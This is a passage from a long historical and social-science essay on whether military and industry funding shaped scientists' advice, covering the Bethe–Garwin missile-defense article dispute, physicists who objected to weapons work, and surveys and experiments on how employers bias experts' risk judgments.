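The doctrine also suited some sponsors much better than others. A university laboratory or a think tank is paid for research, so it loses little when the government declines to build the weapon. A manufacturer makes far more from building a system than from studying it. If contractors had controlled their advisers, the advisers would probably not have kept recommending against the most profitable step. Wilson's thesis is therefore more convincing about research organizations than about missile companies,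 although some companies did earn most of their income from studies.

Military research also gave its experts unusual authority. Matias cites a review by Commander Michael Axel, who argues that because countries rarely use nuclear weapons, policymakers have to rely on experts' forecasts. Nobody could find out in advance whether a missile defense would work in a real war.

### The article of March 1968

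The Army and the Air Force signed the first contracts for studies of an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system in 1955, according to *Advice and Dissent*, a book on scientists as government advisers. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building a missile defense around Moscow. President Johnson, under pressure at home, responded with Sentinel, a plan to protect American cities from Chinese missiles. Ralph Lapp, the self-employed physicist who had warned about fallout, said its real aim was to deprive the Republicans of an issue.

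The American system had two kinds of interceptor. Time's *Nuclear weapons ABM dangers* describes the Spartan, which would explode a one-megaton warhead above the atmosphere, and the smaller, faster Sprint, which would chase whatever got past the Spartan.

Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, criticized antiballistic missile systems in *Scientific American* in March 1968. The basic difficulty is that an attacker can send decoys along with the warheads. Above the atmosphere there is no air to slow them, so a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and the defender may have to shoot at both. Lower down, the air slows the balloons more than the warheads, but by then only seconds are left, and a Sprint interceptor can protect only a small area. A silo is easier to defend than a city because it is small and hardened, and because a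 country can lose some silos and still retaliate.

The article made Bethe and Garwin famous as opponents of missile defense. But in Wilson's account, as Matias retells it, they submitted a draft that supported the weapon, and the magazine turned it into an article against the weapon through "assertive hand-holding." Later scientists took the two men as models of the independent expert, unaware that they had contracts with weapons makers at the time.

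Wilson also told the story in an article of January 5, 2026, and argued that the two physicists served the system they criticized. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published the article and summarized the charge as private work on behalf of the administration's policy. Wilson conceded that it was hard to say why the physicists had accepted the magazine's changes, but he inferred that they "seem to have calculated" that they could oppose the Pentagon publicly and still be insiders. The historian Barton Bernstein (2026), in *Responsibility in scholarship*, quotes both the concession and the inference, and thinks the inference goes well beyond the evidence.

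Garwin did remain an insider. An online biography, *Richard Garwin*, lists him as a member of PSAC, the White House science committee, from 1962 to 1965 and again from 1969 to 1972, so he rejoined the year after the article came out. He also belonged to Jason, a group of university scientists who advised the Pentagon. In February 1968, a month before publication, he flew to Vietnam to check on the electronic barrier against infiltration. This is consistent with a calculation like the one Wilson describes, but also with officials valuing Garwin's advice enough to put up with his criticism.

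Even if Wilson's account is right, Bethe and Garwin are an odd example of dependence muting physicists' doubts. A physicist who fears losing money or access should be more critical in private than in public, but Wilson describes both men as tougher on missile defense in public. If their sponsors influenced them, they influenced what the two men recommended in private.

### Three defenses of Bethe and Garwin

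The *Bulletin* later published four replies, all hostile to Wilson's article. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, who had worked with both Bethe and Garwin, defended their integrity in February 2026. The security scholar Herbert Lin titled his response to Wilson's historiography *Facts and physics still matter*. Garwin's son Tom called the article a "false and incoherent vilification."

In *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, von Hippel says he thinks Nixon disbanded PSAC in 1973 probably in significant part because of Garwin's public dissent. If so, Garwin's dissent reduced his own influence, because it helped destroy the committee that gave him access to the president. Holdren, Jeanloz and von Hippel (2025), in *Remembering Richard Garwin, physicist and science adviser*, call him "relentlessly candid" as an adviser.

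These are tributes by friends, and von Hippel mentions that Garwin supported him as a junior colleague. They are good evidence that Garwin annoyed people in power, but they can't show that he never slanted his advice.

Garwin's security clearance also helped critics who had none. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Memories of Dick Garwin*, a colleague recalls that officials could usually dismiss outsiders' calculations by saying the outsiders had not seen the classified information, but not when Garwin was a coauthor. Keeping a clearance, which looks like a compromise in Wilson's account, therefore made some of the criticism stronger.

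The article can also be defended without appealing to anyone's character. Whether decoys fool a radar is a question of physics, so a physicist who read the *Scientific American* article could check its reasoning without knowing who had paid the authors. If the reasoning was sound, the article was a good argument against the system even if an editor had pushed them into making it. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to dismiss the article, but a weaker one to Wilson, who is asking why the two men gave the government different advice, if they did.

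### Bernstein's objections

Bernstein's reply, published on April 3, deals mostly with documents, and his points vary a lot in weight.

He starts with PSAC's 1960 recommendation on Nike-Zeus, an early Army missile defense. The committee wrote that "there may be valid arguments," and Wilson reported that there *were* "valid arguments." Wilson wrongly turned a tentative remark into a firm one, but the error is small because the committee had not ruled such arguments out. The correction mainly makes one wonder how carefully Wilson handled the other quotations.

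Bernstein has a similar complaint about Wilson's account of funding. Wilson says that Bethe recommended $335 million for missile defense in 1960. Bernstein compared Bethe's letter with the committee memorandum it refers to, found Bethe's position very ambiguous, and thinks Bethe may have been endorsing a cut of $63 million. The two readings might both be right, since Bethe could have recommended a large budget that was still a reduction. But a cut would make Bethe look less like an advocate, and Wilson should have mentioned the possibility.

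Wilson's omission from the 1965 report matters more. That October, PSAC's Strategic Military Panel wrote 18 pages on missile defense. Bernstein agrees that Wilson quotes them accurately, but Wilson's article leaves out the panel's warning, on the third page, that deploying a defense might be to the "long-term net disadvantage of the United States." Bernstein thinks the rest of the report should be read with that warning in mind. He suggests that the panel's eleven members disagreed and compromised, giving supporters of missile defense design work and continued research instead of the funded system they wanted.

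Wilson says that Bethe and his colleagues served the missile defense program, and he should have mentioned that they also told the government it might be a bad idea to deploy a missile defense. But the warning does much less damage to Wilson's larger thesis, because the panel also recommended more research, which amounted to recommending development without deployment. Bernstein's theory of a compromise would explain this as well as Wilson's theory of interests would, though Bernstein admits that nobody can confirm his theory without other papers from the panel.

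Garwin's letter of July 1969 is the best evidence against the charge of concealment. By then Nixon had replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, a missile defense system meant to protect missile silos from a Soviet attack. PSAC had opposed the change because Soviet countermeasures could defeat the system. Garwin sent every US senator three pages opposing Safeguard, arguing that it cost too much, would do little to protect the missiles, and wasn't needed yet. On the first page he wrote, "I have contributed to the development of the concepts used in Safeguard." He also urged other scientists and engineers to speak out. According to Bernstein, Wilson gave the letter one short sentence.

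Garwin was not hiding his work on missile defense, since he described it in a letter to a hundred politicians. However, he sent the letter sixteen months after the article, and in it he disclosed technical work rather than fees. He also said openly that he would support a different system designed to protect many "low-value targets," so he was not against missile defense as such, and it is hard to see what he could have been concealing about his views.

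Bernstein believes that Garwin, while at IBM, probably did not consult for any outside defense contractor after 1952, and asks what firm evidence there is that he did. If Bernstein is right, a central part of Wilson's case against Garwin fails. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Richard L. Garwin* describes 40 years at IBM during which he also taught at Columbia and consulted for the government. Consulting for the government is different from taking a missile company's money, but it still gives a person a reason to stay on good terms with officials. IBM also sold computers to the military, so Garwin's salary was not completely separate from defense spending.

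Bethe is a harder case for the critics because, by his own account, he consulted for a warhead designer in the 1950s. Bernstein objects that Wilson assumes the money shaped Bethe's views without showing how. It is not obvious which way the money would have biased him. A company that makes warheads might want the United States to stay out of missile defense so that the Soviets would too, or it might welcome a Soviet defense because the Air Force would then need better warheads.

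Bernstein also doubts that the published article was as absolute as the magazine made it sound. *Scientific American* claimed that the countermeasures would nullify Sentinel and every other system so far imagined, but Bethe and Garwin wrote only of reducing the effectiveness of an elaborate system. Jeremy Bernstein, a physicist and no relation, wrote in 1980 that their article left open the possibility of defending a single point such as a missile site. On this reading, their public and private positions were closer than Wilson thinks, because they never completely opposed missile defense in public. But it also gives some support to Wilson's account of the drafting, because an editor who wanted a clear argument against missile defense would have had reason to press them for a less qualified one.

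Wilson does not seem to have answered these criticisms in print. Harvard University's list of his publications includes the January article but no reply to its critics, and the *Bulletin*'s page on Bethe doesn't include a reply either.

### Whether convenient advice shows influence

Wilson and his critics disagree about whether a recommendation that suits a sponsor is evidence of the sponsor's influence. Wilson notes that advisers with ties to weapons research kept recommending it, and concludes that the ties shaped their advice. His critics think the advisers recommended what they honestly thought best. Much of this disagreement would remain even if both sides agreed on every document.

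The advice of experts with defense contracts is evidence that the contracts influenced them, but its strength depends on what the same experts would have said without the sponsor. Suppose 90 percent of advisers with contracts would recommend more research on missile defense, and 80 percent of otherwise similar advisers without contracts would too. The contracts would then account for only 10 of every 90 recommendations from advisers who had them. If the figure without contracts were 30 percent, they would account for 60 of the 90. Wilson has plenty of evidence about advisers with contracts, but he also needs the figure for those without them. That figure is hard to find because hardly any Americans knew as much about missile defense without having worked for the government.

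Lapp, who worked for himself, attacked the ABM decision and proposed instead a patrol of Polaris submarines with high-yield nuclear weapons aimed at Chinese targets. His case is slight evidence that a critic did not need the backing of a weapons laboratory to oppose a defense and propose more deterrence. But Lapp is one person, and he was proposing to deploy existing technology rather than asking for research.

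Some advisers also gave advice that did not suit their sponsors. Bethe and Garwin opposed deploying ABM systems for decades, and in 1991 they were still urging Congress not to weaken the ABM Treaty of 1972, which strictly limited American and Soviet missile defenses. Their persistence suggests that they did not take this position for appearances. Wilson could reply that the treaty left room for research, so the research organizations did fine under it.

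Garwin's reasons were often technical. The Last Word on Nothing's *Garwin Died* quotes him as saying, "I'm not in favor of deploying systems that don't work." Publishers Weekly describes Wilson's R&D elites as criticizing policy on the same grounds. Such criticism always leaves open the possibility that more research will produce a system that does work. Yet Garwin also considered the larger question, saying that nuclear weapons were much more a problem for American security than a benefit to it.

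The sponsors could have influenced the debate without changing any adviser's mind. Officials choose their advisers and had little reason to invite someone who wanted to abolish the laboratories. A panel picked this way would sincerely and consistently prefer research to disarmament. Such selection would produce nearly everything Wilson describes except the concealment. It also explains how the same people could help stop a deployment and still be useful to the research system that employed them.

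Advisers could also serve a weapons program while arguing against it, because officials could make use of their advice anyway. *Advice and Dissent* describes how the government publicly misrepresented confidential scientific advice about how well Sentinel and Safeguard would work. While the advice was secret, the public could not tell that the experts were less enthusiastic than the officials who cited them.

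### The missing papers

The drafts and letters behind the *Scientific American* article would show what Bethe and Garwin thought of Sentinel before the magazine's editor, Dennis Flanagan, intervened. Bernstein wants to see everything the three men wrote on the subject from about mid-November 1967 to late March 1968. If Bethe and Garwin supported Sentinel as a whole in the first draft, Wilson's account of the editing is basically right. If they supported only a light defense of missile sites, Flanagan may have only cut a qualification. The drafts might be in the magazine's files even if they are not in Bethe's or Garwin's papers.

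To test the case about money, historians need different records, mainly dated contracts and payments, which they could compare with each man's advice before and after he was paid. Garwin's papers, at the American Philosophical Society, were mostly open by late 2024, so historians can look there for records of his outside consulting after 1952. For the 1965 panel, they would need the members' letters and earlier drafts of the report to see who wanted the warning about deployment and who wanted the research.

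The biggest obstacle is that the government has closed Bethe's papers to researchers for national security reasons. Wilson used six documents from the collection in his article before it was closed. Bernstein has asked Wilson to put his copies online, together with the related documents he cites in the book.

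## When physicists paid by the military refused or objected

Bethe and Garwin criticized missile defense while remaining advisers. Other scientists refused military work or told the government not to build a weapon, and their actions are the hardest to reconcile with the view that defense money kept physicists quiet. These cases may show that the dependence was weak, or that these scientists risked little by objecting because they had tenure or other funding, or because they expected the weapon to fail. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the objectors stood to lose and what happened to them.

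### Wiener's letter

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, declined to work on the atomic bomb but did other research for the government during the war. Afterward, a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of one of his wartime papers. Wiener refused and published his reply in the *Atlantic Monthly* as *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He wrote that such missiles could in practice only "kill foreign civilians indiscriminately," and that he did not expect to publish any future work that "irresponsible militarists" could use to do damage. Strand, in *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*, reports that Wiener also canceled a talk at a symposium on calculating machines in January 1947 because the military was paying for the symposium.

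Wiener's refusal didn't keep the paper from the company, because the paper belonged to the government, which could hand it over. He admitted that his protest was only a matter of form. He also needed much less from a patron than a physicist with an accelerator did. But although he was one of the military's best-known critics, he still had ties to its funding. Bridger recounts that the Office of Naval Research and other military funders supported MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, which was partly Wiener's idea.

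Leo Szilard and a handful of others moved into biology, medicine and other fields with less obvious military uses, but most physicists and chemists did not consider changing fields a reasonable response.

### The report of October 1949

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and others pressed for a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. The AEC asked its General Advisory Committee whether to start the program. Eight of the nine members met at the end of October, and none endorsed it.

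The members of the General Advisory Committee disagreed about what the United States should promise about the hydrogen bomb. A majority of six, including Oppenheimer and the presidents of Harvard and Caltech, James Conant and Lee DuBridge, wanted to renounce it unconditionally. They wrote that it "should never be produced" (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They argued that it might become a weapon of genocide because its destructive power had no upper limit, and that existing atomic bombs were enough to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light," but they wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that cheated, even without inspectors.

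These advisers did not object because they expected the bomb to fail. They gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing one within five years. They did have technical complaints, mainly that nobody could find out whether a design worked without exploding it. In December DuBridge added an argument about cost, which Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, reconstruct:

1. The area a bomb destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its energy. A Super with 1,000 times the energy of a fission bomb would therefore destroy 100 times the area.
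2. Few targets are that large, so about thirty fission bombs would do the same job.
3. Each Super would use up material and reactor time that could have produced eight fission bombs.
4. After allowing for the extra time and effort, the Super would be only two or three times cheaper for the area destroyed.

This is an argument for the older bomb. The whole committee turned down one very large project but encouraged the AEC, its patron, to spend more on other weapons work. In the same report, the members recommended studies of how to expand production of fissionable material, more effort on atomic weapons for the battlefield, and a new source of neutrons.

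Their views had also changed too quickly for the AEC's money to explain it. The committee had supported slow work on the Super since early 1947. On October 21, Oppenheimer wrote that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, and nine days later he signed the majority statement. Galison and Bernstein attribute much of the change to Conant, who had said the bomb would be built over his dead body.

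The members risked losing influence more than income. Besides the two university presidents, the committee included the director of Bell Laboratories and an executive of the United Fruit Company. Truman overruled them on January 31, 1950. Some asked whether they should resign, but the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, urged them to stay. Oppenheimer's secretary had predicted that the report would get him into trouble, and his opposition to the bomb came up at his 1954 hearing. By some accounts, Conant's opposition kept him from becoming president of the National Academy of Sciences, but DuBridge later became President Nixon's science adviser.

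### Twelve physicists in public

Truman had barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing the Super. A few days after he decided to develop it, twelve prominent physicists meeting in New York protested publicly. Eleven were professors of physics, and the other directed a department at the Carnegie Institution. One was the retiring president of the American Physical Society. Most had held important posts in the wartime bomb, radar or fuse projects. A copy of their statement survives in the correspondence of Szilard and Bethe.

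A group of physicists led by Hans Bethe wrote that no nation had the right to use a hydrogen bomb, "no matter how righteous its cause." But they asked only that the United States promise never to use one first. They accepted that the country might develop the bomb to prevent its use, and none of them promised not to work on it. Bethe was working on it himself within about a year.

The statement had little effect on policy. On February 9, Truman told reporters that he saw no need for the commission the FAS had requested to review policy in light of the bomb. In a poll taken around the time of his decision, 73 percent of Americans supported building the bomb and 18 percent did not. Signing did not ruin the prospects of the signers whose careers are easy to follow. Frederick Seitz later headed the National Academy of Sciences, and Bethe joined the White House science committee.

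News that Klaus Fuchs had spied for the Soviets broke the same week. According to the FBI director's notes, Lewis Strauss of the AEC said it would make many scientists "very careful of what they say publicly." Strauss, who badly wanted the bomb, was counting on fear of suspicion rather than grants to keep physicists quiet.

Some scientists may have refused privately. Mather (1950), in *Prof. Kirtley F. Mather, February 19, 1950*, said that a few had informally vowed to do no research meant for destruction, and that the AEC was having extreme difficulty recruiting for the hydrogen bomb. If there was a shortage of recruits, it didn't last, since the theoretical division at Los Alamos grew by more than half that year.

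### MIT in 1969

By the late 1960s the federal government paid for almost 90 percent of the research on MIT's campus, and the Defense Department paid for more than a third. MIT also ran two big defense laboratories. Lincoln Laboratory worked on radar and missile defense and got 98 percent of its money from the Defense Department. The Instrumentation Laboratory, under the engineer Charles Stark Draper, designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and for the Navy's Polaris and Poseidon missiles.

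A few young physicists at MIT, mostly graduate students, proposed that scientists stop research for a day to protest the Vietnam War and the military's use of science. They recruited Victor Weisskopf and other well-known professors, but the students and professors soon quarreled. The professors formed the Union of Concerned Scientists, while the students kept a separate group that wanted MIT to give up all Defense Department research money.

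MIT canceled classes on March 4, 1969, which made attending the protest fairly safe. Audiences often filled a 1,200-seat hall, and students at more than fifty universities took part in related protests. Yet work continued much as usual in most of MIT's laboratories. A letter to DuBridge about the militarization of science drew more signers from physics than from any other MIT department, while some engineers circulated petitions against the protest.

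In April MIT appointed a panel to review the two laboratories. Its transcripts, which Bridger has gone through, contain some of the best evidence on how defense money affected the people paid with it. Joel Resnick of Lincoln testified that the laboratory had reviewed Sentinel and had told the Defense Department clearly that it would not be effective. He credited this independence to the laboratory's tie to MIT. Paul Easton, a physicist who had worked at Lincoln in 1967 and 1968, gave a less flattering account. He said most of his group thought missile defense would not work and laughed at the congressmen who believed in it, but did the research anyway, mainly because they wanted one another's respect. Easton thought that belonging to a team whose chain of command ended with the secretary of defense "does something to your head."

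Easton was disenchanted with the place and Resnick was defending it, but they agree that the staff could see the weapon was poor, even though the Defense Department paid nearly all their bills. Easton's account suggests that seeing this made little difference to what the staff did.

Most people who wrote to the panel defended the laboratories. Bridger counts 173 letters and 254 petition signatures for the laboratories or the status quo, and 25 letters and just over a hundred signatures against. A union representing 860 laboratory workers threatened to go to court if MIT cut back the research. One would expect this if people protect their jobs. Noam Chomsky, an MIT linguist on the panel, also pointed to selection. The laboratories hired people who would accept a security clearance and defense money, so their advice came from a limited range of opinion, however honest the staff were.

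The panel recommended that MIT keep both laboratories, end the Poseidon work and move toward civilian research. MIT replaced Draper as director, which made him a hero to supporters of defense research. It tried the plan for several months, then gave up in May 1970 and announced that it would separate from the Instrumentation Laboratory. Outside observers suspected that MIT could not find enough civilian money. The laboratory, renamed for Draper, became independent in 1973 and continued to design missile guidance. Lincoln stayed with MIT, and by the early 1980s about a quarter of its budget came from Reagan's missile-defense program.

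A much smaller laboratory did change patrons. In 1966 MIT's Fluid Mechanics Laboratory had $300,000 in defense contracts, all related to spaceflight and to missiles reentering the atmosphere. Its members grew uneasy and applied their knowledge to air pollution, desalination and medicine. By 1969 their outside funding had doubled, and only 35 percent of it came from defense. If the $300,000 was all their outside funding in 1966, their defense money fell only to about $210,000. They became less dependent on defense by growing, which would have been much harder for a laboratory with 1,900 employees.

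### The pledge against missile-defense money

In May 1985 scientists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge to refuse money from Reagan's two-year-old Strategic Defense Initiative. Within six months John Kogut, an Illinois physicist, reported that at least 54 percent of the faculty in the country's top 14 physics departments had signed. At Princeton, Berkeley, Caltech and several other universities, the share was half or more.

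These figures are better evidence than the Pauling petition because they are shares of whole departments, whereas nobody knows how many people declined to sign the petition. They do come from the campaign's side, since the disarmament group SANE publicized them. But in a 1986 poll by the National Academy of Sciences, more than 80 percent of some 450 members in relevant fields also opposed the program.

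Most of these professors gave up little by signing. The program was new, so they were turning down money they didn't yet have, and many physicists worked on subjects that a missile-defense office would never have paid for. SANE itself said that many of the signers ordinarily accepted other military funding, and they could keep those grants, including any from the Navy, while refusing this project.

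The profession had been much more timid in 1968. Charles Schwartz, a Berkeley physicist who had held an Air Force grant, wanted the American Physical Society to let members vote on public questions such as the Vietnam War. Only 248 of more than 24,000 members signed his petition, and letters to *Physics Today* ran more than four to one against him. Some physicists wrote that they worried political statements might affect federal funding for major projects. Teller also opposed Schwartz, but he made one exception for questions of fact on which all reputable physicists agreed and which the public had misunderstood.

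The society's 1987 study of directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and particle beams, was the discouraging report from Bloembergen's group, most of whose members had ties to the program. The society commissioned it soon after Reagan's announcement and kept it unclassified. It came close to meeting Teller's condition, although Teller had been one of the main promoters of missile defense. In a study the same year, Livermore, a weapons laboratory with a large share of the program's contracts, called the technology deeply vulnerable.

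The study group examined whether beams could destroy missiles, a question physicists could answer without challenging the program's purpose. According to SANE, the signers of the pledge also thought missile defense would be dangerous and destabilizing. Physicists who depended on the program took part in the technical criticism, while the organized refusal came from university departments.

### What the objectors gave up

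Some of these physicists objected to weapons they expected to work. Expected failure helps explain the opposition to missile defense, but Wiener thought guided missiles would be effective at killing people, and the advisers of 1949 expected the hydrogen bomb to work. At MIT, the Union of Concerned Scientists wanted to stop testing of missiles with several independently aimed warheads because a successful test would be irreversible. Easton's colleagues, meanwhile, kept working on a weapon they thought would fail.

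Job security explains more, since the objectors of 1949 and 1950 were eminent people in secure positions and Kogut's percentages are for faculty. The main exception is the students who started the MIT protest. They had less to lose because they had not yet built careers on defense contracts, and many feared being drafted.

Objectors often had other funding, but much of it was military too. Refusing one project was easier when the same patron funded many others, so a physicist could depend heavily on the armed services and still condemn a particular bomb. Defense money therefore did not simply buy silence, but physicists may rarely have objected when they would have had to give up support they already had. The Fluid Mechanics Laboratory gave up some of its support, and Kistiakowsky and a few other advisers gave up their posts over Vietnam, but there are not many such cases.

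The staffs of the weapons laboratories had the most to lose and generally defended their work. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, whom Bridger cites, interviewed scientists at Livermore about the protesters at its gates in the 1980s. Many of the scientists had opposed the Vietnam War and sympathized with environmentalists, but they believed that nuclear weapons prevented wars. Gusterson concluded that the protests strengthened this belief in many of them. They may have held it because their jobs depended on it, or it may have been why they chose weapons work.

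## Studies of scientists' employers and their risk judgments

Interviews like Gusterson's cannot show whether scientists' jobs shaped their beliefs or their beliefs led them to their jobs. Social scientists have tried to find out by surveying hundreds of experts and comparing them by employer, and by running experiments that randomly assign who has an interest in the answer. The surveys cover real scientists, but their beliefs may have influenced their choice of job. The experiments avoid that problem, but most of the participants are students with very little at stake.

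### Nuclear waste

Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, compared how 1,011 scientists and engineers judged the risks of nuclear energy and nuclear waste. Regardless of field, those who worked for universities or for state and local governments saw greater risks than those who worked for federal organizations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants. Life scientists also saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Similarly, biologists had signed Pauling's 1957 petition more readily than physicists.

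The differences between employers were statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce them. But with a thousand respondents, even a modest difference can be significant, so significance alone doesn't show that the employer mattered much.

*Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, a 1991 report by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, seems to cover the same 1,011 people. Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, paid for the report. The respondents belonged to the American Association for the Advancement of Science and lived in Colorado or New Mexico, two states with large federal nuclear facilities. A quarter saw extreme risk or a lot of risk in permanent storage of the waste, while 43 percent saw slight risk or none.

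Politics is a rival explanation for scientists' risk judgments. In *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, Rothman and Lichter (1987) argued that some elite groups' worry about new technologies was partly a stand-in for ideological criticism of American society. Yet Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that scientists' positions on a liberal-to-conservative scale did not predict their views of nuclear waste after controlling for other beliefs.

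This result is weaker evidence against the influence of politics than it seems. The strongest predictors in the analysis were whether scientists thought existing technology could make the waste acceptably safe and whether they thought the only solution was to stop producing it. Both are very close to the judgment of risk. If liberal scientists distrust the technology and therefore think the waste dangerous, controlling for distrust will hide the effect of their politics. The analysis also left out employers, so it cannot show how much of the difference between employers was political.

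### Toxicologists in industry, universities and government

Toxicologists study how chemicals harm living things, and much of their evidence comes from rats and mice. It is hard to determine whether a chemical that causes cancer in rats also causes it in people, and companies that sell chemicals have a large stake in the answer. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology for *Intuitive Toxicology*. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the survey with 150 Canadian toxicologists in 1993 (*Intuitive Toxicology II*) and 312 British ones in 1994 (*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996). About a third of the people they wrote to in Canada and Britain replied.

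All three groups read a statement that if a study produces evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, "we can be reasonably sure" it will cause cancer in humans. The table gives the share who agreed.

| Country | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain | 30% | 39% | 35% |

Toxicologists in industry were the most doubtful in every country, which Neil and colleagues called an affiliation bias. But the gap between industry and university toxicologists varied, from 27 points in the United States to 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. By a rough calculation from the group sizes, chance alone could have produced either the Canadian or the British gap, but it is much less likely to have produced three gaps in the same direction.

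The answers to a more general statement look worse for industry than the gap does. In Britain, 52 percent of industry toxicologists but only 37 percent of academics agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. When the statement specified that the animals had developed cancer, agreement fell by 22 points in industry and rose by 2 among academics. In Canada, it fell by 26 points in industry and 13 among academics. Industry toxicologists apparently trusted animal tests less when the tests found cancer, which is consistent with motivated reasoning.

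The same pattern could also reflect good judgment. Animals in cancer studies often get very high doses, and 86 percent of the British toxicologists thought such studies overestimate the human risk because some harmful effects occur only at those doses. Toxicologists in industry had done more product testing than academics, so they may have known the problem better.

There are also signs of selection. British academics were at least 15 percentage points more likely than industry toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk in prescription drugs, chemical pollution at work, suntanning and alcoholic drinks. Self-interest could explain the difference on the first two, but a chemical company has nothing to gain from its toxicologists' views on suntanning. Perhaps industry attracts people who worry less about hazards in general. If so, part of the gap over animal cancers existed before they joined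 it.

Sex explains very little of the gap. Women rated nearly every hazard higher than men did, and they made up 38 percent of the British academics but only 23 percent of the industry toxicologists. For that difference in sex ratio to account for the whole 10-point gap over animal cancers, women's rate of agreement with the statement would have to have been more than 60 percentage points higher than men's. Differences in experience are harder to rule out, and Slovic and colleagues concluded that only further research could determine the causes.

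### Weapons laboratories and low doses of radiation

In *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006) asked the old fallout question in a survey of technical staff at four national laboratories, including the weapons laboratories Los Alamos and Sandia. They also surveyed members of the activist network of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), which MIT professors had formed in 1969. They analyzed replies from 872 laboratory staff and 865 UCS members with a master's degree or a doctorate. Sandia helped pay for this survey too.

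The respondents chose the relationship between low doses and cancer that they thought most likely, then the one they thought regulators should assume when setting safety standards.

| Relationship | Laboratories: most likely | UCS: most likely | Laboratories: for standards | UCS: for standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 70% | 48% | 28% | 16% |
| Linear no-threshold | 12% | 21% | 43% | 36% |
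| Small doses do disproportionate harm | 3% | 10% | 17% | 36% |
| Don't know | 15% | 21% | 12% | 12% |

The questionnaire defined the threshold answer loosely, as a "quadratic" relationship with minimal effects below some dose. The 70 percent therefore includes both people who think small doses do a little harm and people who think they do none.

A 22-point gap on a question of fact is substantial, but even if laboratory work caused all of it, about two thirds of the laboratory staff who believed in a threshold would have believed in one anyway. The effect of laboratory work is probably smaller than the gap, because the UCS is not an employer and people join it because they agree with it. The two groups also had different training, since 47 percent of the laboratory staff were engineers and 4 percent life scientists, compared with 11 and 29 percent in the UCS. Barke and colleagues expected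 selection, peer influence and organizational interests to contribute to such differences, but they did not separate their effects.

The answers about safety standards do not fit the dependence claim well. Leaving out people who answered "don't know," 53 percent of the laboratory staff and 50 percent of the UCS group wanted regulators to assume a more dangerous relationship than the one they thought most likely. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the laboratories, had good financial reasons to prefer the opposite. A government estimate put the cost of one waste repository at $35 billion if the public could receive 100 millirem a year, and at more than $1 trillion if the limit was below 10. Staff who reasoned on their employer's behalf would have recommended the threshold, but only 28 percent did.

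Barke and colleagues analyzed which scientists took this cautious step, controlling for age, sex, field, political ideology and several kinds of values. Neither membership in the laboratories or the UCS nor political ideology made a discernible difference, although the UCS members were far more liberal. Scientists with egalitarian views were more likely to recommend the most cautious assumption, and those who thought experts should decide about technology were in some cases less likely to be cautious. All the variables together explained about 17 percent of the variation. The analysis starts from what scientists already believed about radiation, so it doesn't explain why more of the laboratory staff believed in a threshold.

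In the fallout dispute, scientists close to the AEC stood out more for their willingness to accept the harm than for low estimates of it. In the survey, laboratory staff gave lower estimates than the activists but were just as cautious. One reason for the difference may be that some scientists thought the weapons program that produced the fallout was essential, whereas survey respondents were not asked to weigh cancer against national security.

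### Giving people an interest at random

Random assignment can remove selection, which controls cannot do completely because researchers can control only for what they have measured. If a coin toss decides which side of a dispute each person takes, the two sides will start out alike on average in politics, training and temperament, and in traits that nobody thought to measure. If their judgments later differ by more than chance would produce, the assignment must be the cause.

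Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, did this with 98 business students, using a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle:

1. Each student became the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, or the defendant.
2. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and background.
3. Each privately guessed what a judge who had read the same pages had awarded. A close guess earned a reward.
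4. Each pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and paid legal fees for every five minutes of delay. If they failed, the judge's award applied.

The judge had awarded $30,560. Under the ordinary procedure, plaintiffs guessed on average about $21,800 more than defendants. Since the students gained by guessing accurately, the gap probably reflected their beliefs rather than a bargaining tactic. Their randomly assigned roles had led them to believe different things about the same documents. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information, and other researchers replicated the basic result in 2019.

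Half of the students had to list the weaknesses of their own case before guessing. This cut the gap to about $4,700, too small to distinguish from zero. Of these pairs, 96 percent settled, compared with 65 percent of the others. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had no effect. Those people expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune.

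Professionals are not obviously better than students at avoiding this bias. Practicing lawyers also lean toward their own side when they predict the results of their cases. Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues surveyed 481 American lawyers about such predictions, according to UC Irvine. But lawyers partly choose which side to work for, so selection could explain some of the bias. Stark and Milyavsky, who assigned 468 law students to a side, report that previous research had found the same kind of bias in lawyers and law students.

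Auditors are a better comparison for scientists than lawyers are, because an auditor's job is to be impartial. In 2002, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged the accounts in several short cases. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others that an outside party had. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30 percent more likely to approve its accounts, even though no company was paying them.

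### Who paid for the drug trial

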